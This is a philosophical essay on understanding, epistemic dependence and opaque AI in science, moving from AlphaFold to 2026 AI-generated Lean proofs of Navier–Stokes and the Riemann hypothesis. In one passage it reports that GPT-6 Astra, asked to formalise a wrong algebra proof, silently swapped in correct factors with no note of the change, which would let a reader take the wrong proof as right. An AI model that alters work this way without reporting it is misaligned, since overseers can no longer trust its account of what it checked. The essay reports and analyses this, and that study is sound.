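Bradford Skow argues that understanding why something happened requires knowing how its cause produced it. Someone can know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, and still not understand why it turned red, because they don't know how acid does this. Reid is in the same position with codeine. Stephen Grimm replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions, and it seems wrong to say that she doesn't understand why just because she can't describe the chemistry.

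Paulina Sliwa takes the middle position that people in the cook's situation have some understanding, though perhaps not a lot. This seems right, and testing the cook would show how much she has. She can predict that her eyes will recover if she leaves the kitchen, but she may have no idea whether chilling the onion first would help. A person who knows more about the mechanism can predict the effects of more changes.

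Some philosophers doubt that understanding involves any special ability. Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding something means knowing a correct explanation of it, and he calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of ability. Even a driver who knows that a traffic light is red must be able to tell when it changes. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, partly because people can be wrong about whether they understand something, just as they can about whether they know it.

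This dispute matters less to an evaluator than to a philosopher. If the abilities are part of understanding, a test of them measures understanding directly, but even if they are only what we should expect from someone who knows a good explanation, passing the test is still evidence that the person knows one.

One awkward case for any test that relies on explanations is a fact that has no explanation. Dellsén discusses an electron that is equally likely to go left or right, so nothing explains why it went left rather than right. A person who realises this understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause. Khalifa, however, thinks the probabilities do explain the outcome. Either way, a fair test has to accept "nothing made it go left" as a good answer.

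The other case is the expert who can't put a skill into words. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025), which is mainly about what scientists can learn with the help of opaque models, gives the example of people who have trained themselves to see tumours in X-rays. Stuart argues that they have a real kind of understanding even if they can't explain their method, because they learned the skill by effort and can control how they use it. If understanding means grasping why something is so, this skill isn't enough on its own. But it is still valuable, and an evaluator who asked only for explanations would miss it.

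### Can one person pass it to another?

The pharmacist needed only a sentence to pass on the knowledge that codeine would harm the patient. Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding can't be passed on this way. A teacher can tell her class how type 2 diabetes works, and every student may believe her without seeing how the parts fit together. Linda Zagzebski thinks this is because people have to see such connections first-hand. Hills instead argues that understanding is an ability, and that it is difficult or impossible to give someone an ability by telling them something. She uses the same idea to explain why it seems odd to take another person's word for whether eating meat is wrong. We want to understand the answer to a moral question, and taking someone's word for it doesn't give us that understanding.

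Grimm's counterexample is someone who arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic". The person who was waiting understands at once why they are late. Kenneth Boyd, who also thinks understanding can pass between people, replies to Zagzebski that believing is first-hand too, since nobody can believe something for someone else, yet people pass on knowledge all the time. Xingming Hu claims more modestly that knowing a cause already involves a little understanding, so anyone who can pass on the knowledge can pass on that much understanding.

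Grimm's example works because the listener already knows how heavy traffic affects a journey, so a single word supplies the missing piece. Similarly, "his enzyme turns codeine into morphine too fast" would be enough for a doctor who knows what morphine does to breathing, but would mean nothing to the patient's six-year-old son. A good explanation can therefore transmit understanding, but only to someone who already has most of what they need to understand it. Burnyeat is still right that an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding. Neither a speaker nor the designer of an assistant that displays explanations can tell from the explanation alone whether it has worked.

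### Turning the abilities into questions

Someone has to question the listener to find out whether they understand. The four kinds of question below can test most of the abilities in these accounts. The details must be new to the listener each time, because people can memorise the answer to a changed case as easily as an explanation. The examples assume a doctor who has heard only about the patient with the fast enzyme.

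| Ask the person to | Example | An answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Explain in their own words** | How would you tell this patient's family why he mustn't take codeine? | His liver turns it into morphine too quickly, so a normal dose could slow his breathing dangerously. |
| **Predict a changed case** | What would codeine do to him if the enzyme hardly worked? | Very little. He would make hardly any morphine and would still be in pain. |
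| **Find a planted error** | A colleague's note says, "Avoid morphine too, because his enzyme will over-activate it." What is wrong with this? | Morphine is already active, and doesn't need this enzyme to make it work. |
| **Apply it to a new problem** | A woman with the same fast enzyme is breastfeeding and wants codeine for pain. Who is at risk? | She is, and so is the baby, because some of the extra morphine will get into her milk. |

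## Whether understanding can be left to an opaque AI system

Reid, the doctor who took the pharmacist's word about codeine, would fail most of these questions. His first patient was still safe because the pharmacist understood the problem. Reid could also call the pharmacist again about the next case.

Scientists depend on one another in much the same way. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) traces the current philosophical discussion of this to John Hardwig in 1985. Research teams divide up their work so finely that often no single member can vouch for the whole result. Hardwig concluded that either only the team knows the result, or a researcher can know it by trusting colleagues for part of the evidence. Philosophers call this reliance on others epistemic dependence. It can be so deep that a statistician on a genetics paper has no idea how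 to check the laboratory work.

But the statistician's colleague does understand the laboratory work, and could explain it to someone able to check it. Suppose an opaque AI system replaces the pharmacist. It is right just as often, but nobody, including its builders, can say why a particular answer is right. Reid would hardly notice the change, but he would have nobody to ask about the next case, and perhaps nobody would understand why this patient shouldn't take the drug.

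Opaque systems don't always leave people in this position, because the output can be clear even when the steps that produced it are not. A language model can explain how the enzyme turns codeine into morphine, and Shah can check that explanation against a textbook and understand it as well as if a colleague had written it. Mathematicians can also understand a machine-made proof if it is written in a form they can read. A system that gives an answer without a reason is a harder case, and the best-known example predicts the shapes of proteins.

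### What AlphaFold gives biologists

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the protein's surface. Laboratories can find the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this is slow and expensive. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical paper about AlphaFold, the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020. By 2024, AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system, had predicted more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and the Nobel committee credited them with solving a 50-year-old problem.

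"The protein-folding problem" can mean finding out what shape a given chain will take, or how its sequence of amino acids determines that shape. AlphaFold has made enormous progress on the first. Its builders trained it on chains whose shapes laboratories had already found, using software that adjusted its internal numbers until its output matched. They built in some biology, but not a general principle of folding, because nobody knows one. Biologists do know a fair amount about the forces involved. For example, oily amino acids tend to end up on the inside of a protein, away from water.

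A biologist who downloads AlphaFold's predicted shape of an enzyme and sees a narrow pocket can explain why one molecule blocks the enzyme and a slightly wider one doesn't, and predict whether a third would fit. She could do well on all four kinds of question about the blocking. But to explain why the chain folds into this shape, or to say what would happen if one amino acid were different, she has to rely on general chemistry, because running AlphaFold again would only give her another shape without a reason for it.

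An opaque AI system can supply a fact that a person uses to understand something else. For example, a biologist can use an enzyme's predicted structure to better understand what the enzyme does, without learning any more about how it folds.

### If nobody can follow the steps

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if a being like that person could never know all of those things. A weather simulation, for instance, does more arithmetic in a second than anyone could check in a lifetime. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This seems sensible, since an engineer can usually follow some parts of a system and not others.

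AlphaFold and language models are opaque in a way that weather simulations are not, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. They are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, with a number on each connection that training adjusts. Someone could read every number in a trained network without finding out what it had learned to respond to. Meteorologists know what all the arithmetic in their simulation is for because they wrote its equations.

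Stuart cites the philosopher Florian Boge's worry that an AI system's opacity gets in the way of understanding. If the inner workings are too complex for people to grasp, they can't be sure that the outputs are justified. There is also a risk that discoveries will far outpace explanations. AlphaFold may already contain the regularity biologists have been looking for, in a form they can't read.

People often understand things through processes they can't follow, which is a good objection to the claim that an opaque process can never lead to understanding. Shah has no idea how her brain connected the enzyme to the slow breathing, but she can explain the connection and use it on the next patient. AlphaFold, by contrast, gives the biologist a shape without an explanation. Opacity keeps people from learning whatever the steps contain and the output leaves out. That may be a great deal with AlphaFold,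 but it may include nothing they need when the output is a readable explanation.

### Sullivan on tying a model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model fails to provide understanding mainly when too little evidence connects it to what it models. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks critics are wrong to blame opacity instead.

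Her first example is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, not a neural network. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and gave every coin the same mild preference, that at least 30 per cent of its neighbours should be of its own kind. Any coin with fewer moved to the nearest free square. After several rounds, the two kinds had separated into different areas. This showed how individual preferences alone could segregate a city, without any racist institutions, but not that they had done so in any real city. Some limited evidence that such preferences were actually a cause came only years later, from studies of real populations.

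Evidence about people helped in understanding cities. Sullivan points out that knowing more about how the model ran would not have helped, since nobody understands cities better by knowing whether the coins are on a board or in a computer, or in which order they move.

She then compares three neural networks, which she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and its makers reported that it beat dermatologists at spotting melanoma. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (It learned mainly from pictures of white skin, and is unreliable on other skin.)

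Another model, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It was more accurate than rival models on conditions as different as schizophrenia and severe diabetes, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having been tested didn't distinguish patients who would develop it from those who wouldn't. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient gives researchers hypotheses to investigate, but it does not yet explain why people fall ill.

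The third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83 per cent of the time. The researchers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network was also responding to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, which those hormones don't explain, so its high accuracy didn't support the theory.

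These cases make it hard to deny that the link matters, but opacity may matter too. Anyone can learn Schelling's rule in a minute, and researchers knew from it what to look for in real cities. They have no such rule for Deep Patient, so they have to guess which connection to test.

Sullivan replies that they can find out enough indirectly. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, and might reveal that it tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. These maps are useful, but each covers only one image. Some of the popular methods for making them are also unreliable. They highlighted much the same parts of an image even after researchers scrambled the numbers that the networks had learned.

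A project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows that the two problems can be hard to separate. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of its programs learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Sullivan could fairly call this a bad link between model and disease, but the researchers caught it because that program, unlike the neural networks in the same project, produced rules they could read.

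So people often find out which link is missing by looking inside the model. Sullivan has since moved some way towards this view. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that a model needs more transparency, as well as more testing against the world, when its mistakes would do more harm.

By her standard, AlphaFold does well on protein shapes, because its builders entered it in blind contests that compared its predictions with structures laboratories had found but not yet published. These contests link AlphaFold to the finished shape but not to the process of folding, so it shows at most that sequence data contain enough information to predict the shape, not how the protein reaches it.

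### Stuart on skill as understanding

The biologist may have become very good at working with AlphaFold, and on Stuart's account this skill could itself be a kind of understanding, like a trained eye for tumours. A person has "pragmatic understanding" of a system if they have the skills to handle it successfully and robustly for their own purposes and deserve credit for acquiring them. Ordinary eyesight doesn't qualify because people don't have to work to acquire it.

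A scientist who learns to use an AI system well gains this kind of understanding of the tool and, indirectly, of whatever the tool is for. Stuart adds that people often need such understanding before they can grasp an explanation. For example, people can't follow an explanation that mentions enthalpy until they have learned to use the concept.

Stuart argues that the AI system has none of this understanding because it isn't responsible for its abilities and isn't aware of what it is doing. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't know what a protein is. Stuart admits that this view is contentious. Barman, Caron, Claasen and de Regt would instead judge the understanding of both people and machines by what they can do, including whether they can give explanations that fit the evidence and answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

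Stuart also says that any laboratory using AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, spread across its scientists and instruments. This seems too generous, because a laboratory could become expert at entering sequences and spotting doubtful predictions without getting any better at answering questions about folding, just as a skilled driver may know nothing about engines. Stuart could reply that the driver does understand something, such as how the car handles on ice, and that pragmatic understanding was never supposed to be an explanation. That's a fair defence, but it means the laboratory understands AlphaFold and how to use the shapes it predicts. Calling this an understanding of *folding* makes it sound like the understanding biologists still lack.

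### The person and the machine as one mind

If understanding can be spread across a laboratory, perhaps it makes no sense to ask what the biologist understands on her own. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument for this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while someone else would remember it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied the idea to current AI, arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include things outside the brain. Engelbart similarly attributed intelligence to the whole system of person, tools and training.

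If the machine is part of the person's mind, however, its mistakes become the person's own. Neural networks can make strange mistakes, such as failing to recognise an obvious car after tiny changes to the picture. The philosopher Michael Wheeler worries that users will absorb such errors without noticing, because people stop paying attention to a tool once they are skilled with it. A master carpenter, for example, thinks about the nail rather than the hammer. Wheeler proposed designing AI systems so that users never stop noticing them.

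Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, think this goes too far. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user called Saira. After a year, she no longer notices the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead. One day the device fails to mention a table that she knows is in her kitchen, and she gives the device her full attention again. Another user, Amna, has an early version that often misses doors. With practice, she learns to rely on it when it speaks but not to take its silence to mean that there is no door. Naeem and Hauser call this relationship epistemic integration, in which the user can rely on a tool without thinking about it but is in a position to notice when it stops being reliable.

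This is a good standard for designers to aim for, but it depends on the user having another way to find out the truth. Saira knows her own kitchen, and if she forgets about the table she will walk into it. A biologist looking at an unfamiliar protein has no such check, perhaps until a drug fails months later. Naeem and Hauser acknowledge that people will have trouble learning the pattern of a tool's failures if they are rare or seem random.

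Even perfect integration would show only that the biologist relies on AlphaFold responsibly. Otto's notebook is a convincing part of his memory because, once he has read the address, he can use that address in every way anyone else could. But the biologist can use what AlphaFold has learned about folding only to get the shape of the next protein, even if we call the two of them one mind.

A language model that can explain and answer follow-up questions is a stronger partner, and a doctor working with one might pass every test in the codeine table. An evaluator should then check whether the model would have passed alone. If so, the doctor is not needed to pass the tests, and even if the pair can be said to understand codeine, that is no reason to think that she does.

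### Relying on a machine that nobody understands

Even someone who only wants the right answer needs a reason to rely on an AI system. Koskinen argues that the usual reasons don't apply to opaque AI. She accepts the common view that scientists must trust their colleagues. Trust goes beyond reliance because it can be betrayed and not only disappointed, so people can only trust someone who is able to take responsibility. People who cross a bridge, for example, are trusting its engineers. Scientists also rely on instruments, but somebody understands each instrument and can answer for it.

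Koskinen says that nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque AI instrument works, so nobody can take full responsibility for it. Treating the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent doesn't solve the problem, because the scientist would have to answer for a part of herself that she can't understand. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how a scientific community can produce knowledge with such instruments.

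Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that taking responsibility doesn't require this much insight. Parents have to answer for the damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is more complicated than any AI system. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably. He worries that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies avoid responsibility by pleading that nobody understands their products.

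The example of the child is weaker than it looks. Parents pay for the broken window, but nobody expects them to guarantee that what the child says is true. A scientist needs that kind of guarantee from a colleague.

Peters's better argument is that human scientists are partly opaque too. People don't have full access to their own thinking, and the reasons they give for a conclusion are sometimes rationalisations. If science required someone to grasp every step, it would have to exclude human researchers as well. Scientists rely instead on outside checks such as peer review, replication and training, and Peters thinks that developers and independent auditors can provide similar checks for AI.

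Koskinen had partly anticipated this. She says that whatever happens in a scientist's head, a claim needs a public justification that others can examine, and that an opaque system may not provide one. Peters responds that software can also produce plausible reasons for an AI system's output after the fact. But a plausible reason is poor evidence that the output is right if it played no part in producing the output and nobody has checked it independently. A good record on similar cases would reassure me more.

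Even if an AI system has a good record, relying on it may not be enough for knowledge. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who uses a reliable but opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The prediction is true and the doctor believes it. Schmidt and colleagues argue that he is lucky to be right, and so doesn't know, because systems sometimes malfunction, he can't check this output, and a mistake would be very serious.

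*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* comes close to the opposite conclusion. It sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science already knows.
- Nothing can be scientific knowledge if no human has any way of accessing it.

The paper gives up the last claim. It borrows Alexander Bird's view that science as an institution can know things that no individual scientist does, and argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle of folding could be one of them. This assumes that AlphaFold contains such a principle. The paper acknowledges that AlphaFold might instead use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature, but sets that question aside.

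It seems easier to give up the second claim. Doctors knew that paracetamol reduces fever before anyone could say how. The paper argues that knowing a general success rate is not the same as knowing that a particular prediction is right, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose. That's true, and it is a reason to test the important predictions, but it isn't a reason to say that science knows a principle nobody can state. Even if science did "know" the principle in Bird's sense, no biologist could use it to explain anything.

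### What people can hand over

A person can get reliable beliefs from an opaque system if someone has tested it on cases like the ones it will face. Whether those beliefs count as knowledge matters less to a designer than the consequences of an error. A biologist choosing which of fifty proteins to study first can accept a few bad predictions, but a doctor treating a cancer patient needs a second source of evidence.

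Search is easier to hand over because, as Peters points out, where an idea came from usually has no bearing on whether the evidence supports it. In drug discovery, one program can propose molecules to fit a protein's shape as predicted by AlphaFold, and chemists then make and test the most promising ones. They usually don't test the predicted shape itself, but if a molecule designed for a particular pocket binds to the protein, that is some evidence that the prediction was about right. If nothing binds, they have lost time and money but haven't come to believe anything false.

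People can also hand over checking when they have decided in advance what counts as correct. A simple program can confirm that a spreadsheet's totals agree with the bank statement, and anyone can see how it does so. If the checker is opaque, someone should first test how many planted errors it catches. The checker also shouldn't be the system that produced the work, or a closely related one, because it may miss the same errors.

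None of this lets the person understand why the answer is right. Reid could leave that to the pharmacist because he could always ask. It is unsettled whether a machine that answered every follow-up question correctly would understand codeine for him, as the pharmacist did, or would only supply more reliable answers. Stuart's account and the behavioural test proposed by Barman and his colleagues lead to different conclusions, and the disagreement is partly about whether understanding requires responsibility.

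No one knows whether AlphaFold's predictions rest on a principle that people could learn. If researchers could extract one and write it down, biologists could learn it, and AlphaFold's opacity would only have delayed their understanding. But AlphaFold may combine an enormous number of small regularities that no shorter rule can summarize. In that case, biologists could have full access to everything it had learned and still find nothing simple enough for a person to hold in mind.

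## Mathematics in 2026: results proved before anyone understands them

AlphaFold gives biologists a protein's shape without explaining why it has that shape. A mathematical proof ought to provide the explanation, since it consists entirely of reasons that anyone who doubts the theorem can check one at a time. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic, another AI company, announced proofs of two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI systems had done much or all of the work. Computers have checked both proofs, but as far as anyone has said publicly, no person understood either one as a whole when it came out.

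Mathematicians had a milder version of this experience in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. Since four colours are enough for every map smaller than the smallest exception, they would be enough for that map too, so no exception can exist.

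Nobody wanted to check all those cases by hand. Haken said two years later that the computer could print the whole thing on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. But people had devised the strategy, and the computer's share was tedious rather than deep, as the mathematician Alexander Gamburd points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Someone who knows the strategy also knows that if one arrangement had failed the computer's test, Appel and Haken would have had to replace it with others and try again. Still, the proof gives no short reason why every case works out.

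### What Lean certifies

Lean, the software that checked both new proofs, is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify. A mathematician types in definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something it has already checked. Authors can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof or add their own assumptions as axioms, so reviewers look for both. Many projects use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

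Putting a proof into this form used to be slow. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, estimated that it takes five to ten times as long as writing the proof. AI systems can now do much of the work, a process known as autoformalisation.

A proof that the kernel accepts is almost certainly free of logical errors, but the kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a Lean file states this exactly, but an earlier line mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel would correctly accept it, but it would bring us no closer to settling Goldbach's conjecture.

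So a person has to read the final statement and every definition it relies on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and easier still if somebody else wrote the statement beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll published the statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to fit one.

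### Ten thousand agents and a telephone call

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main one is:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (how thick it is) and *f* is any outside force. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right-hand side adds up the forces on it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time.

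On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. Its centre shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

Rearranging the equation shows where the difficulty lies:

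*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*

It is easy to write down a motion that breaks down and then calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, so the example doesn't count. OpenAI's system had to find a motion for which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so exactly that *f* stays smooth. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid's motion can break down without an outside force.

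OpenAI's researchers began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. Nearly a hundred agents soon settled one of the easier questions, about fluids with no viscosity, so the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof around 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable released model, took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

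The results were a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. The researchers chose the problem and decided which ideas to spread, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone following the argument from beginning to end. Gamburd, who wrote soon afterwards, knew of nobody who publicly claimed to have read the paper in full.

The theorem at the end of the Lean code is short, and Gamburd reproduces one version in a few lines. Roughly, for every positive viscosity there is a flow with certain "candidate properties", driven by a force for which no "global smooth solution" exists. The kernel checks the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, but a reviewer has to compare the definitions of those two terms with Clay's official wording.

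The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had shown that an outside force can make a smooth flow break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes this problem as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. They had also used AI and Lean, but Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd reports that Tao found this "a refreshing change" from communicating with AI's help.

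In half an hour, a listener can find out whether the caller understands a proof like this by interrupting to ask why a step is there or what would happen without it, though checking the proof would take longer. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent a year on their work and OpenAI's researchers had spent less than a week. But it shows that using AI to find a proof doesn't prevent people from understanding it.

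### The proof people read and the proof Lean checked

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't establish that the company's 166-page paper is correct, because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument.

They demonstrate this with school algebra. It is true that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without any note of the change, and the proof passed. Someone who saw only that it had passed could easily conclude that the wrong proof was right.

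Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with an input *F* and a solution *N*⁻¹*F*. It limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be, given the size of *F* and *its* derivatives. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different limits:

Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>

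Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>

The subscript outside each pair of bars is the number of derivatives considered, and *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> are constants. Controlling *m* derivatives of the solution requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean code. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and it uses a slightly different method. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a substantially different argument.

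Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The extra derivative doesn't invalidate the theorem, because *F* is smooth and has as many derivatives as needed. But it matters to someone who wants to understand the theorem, because the argument Lean checked is 616,000 lines of code and differs from the one they can read.

The same paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, so no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful to every text. Experts can still compare two versions of one lemma, as Bastounis and colleagues did with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

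### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his next proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, without a full paper. In the note, he said that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

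Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on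 a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

The proof depended on Alpöge's ideas, and he could presumably explain why he replaced Stepanov's technique. But he couldn't answer every question about the theorem when he announced it, a position few mathematicians have been in before. He says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

The computer check, by contrast, took a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checkers in addition to Lean's own kernel. Two of these have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, which is a good answer to worries about bugs in the checker. Two other tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the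 version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a record of his checks. All 175,187 modules of the code passed, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). These theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis that covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Many results in number theory assume some general version of the hypothesis. Those that need only this one no longer depend on an unproved assumption, so mathematicians can use them with confidence before anyone understands the proof.

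### How far digestion has got

Before either proof appeared, Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay dated 18 August, that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof three weeks later.

Tao argues that solving a problem takes five stages, and that mathematicians rarely had to distinguish them while proofs were scarce. They have to find a proof, verify it, and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it by working out its ideas and using them in their own research. Finally, the result has to be incorporated into textbooks, often with a better proof than the first one. If AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, unexplained proofs will pile up, causing what Tao calls "proof indigestion".

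| Stage | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Find a proof** | OpenAI announced it on 8 September | Alpöge announced it on 20 November |
| **Verify it** | OpenAI published the Lean code, so anyone can run the check | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |
| **Write it up clearly** | A 166-page paper that differs from the Lean proof in places | A four-page note, and a draft guide by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, according to unwire.hk |
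| **Digest and accept it** | Clay said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Gamburd | Clay was still considering in December whether to award the prize |
| **Put it in textbooks** | Not yet | Not yet |

Mathematicians have barely begun to digest the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's outline explains what the vortex does, but not why the large terms cancel or which change to the vortex would spoil the effect. Bastounis and colleagues have read parts of the paper closely, but they were looking for differences from the Lean code rather than trying to explain the proof. In November, the Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* still questioned whether OpenAI's result would stand up to scrutiny. That seems too sceptical about the theorem, given the Lean check, but fair about the written proof.

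The Riemann proof isn't much further along. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by it but noted that no human yet fully understood it, as International Business Times Australia reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Before Clay awards its prize, its rules normally require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians around the world accept it. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". But a two-year wait makes sense if the purpose is to reward a proof that people have understood as well as checked.

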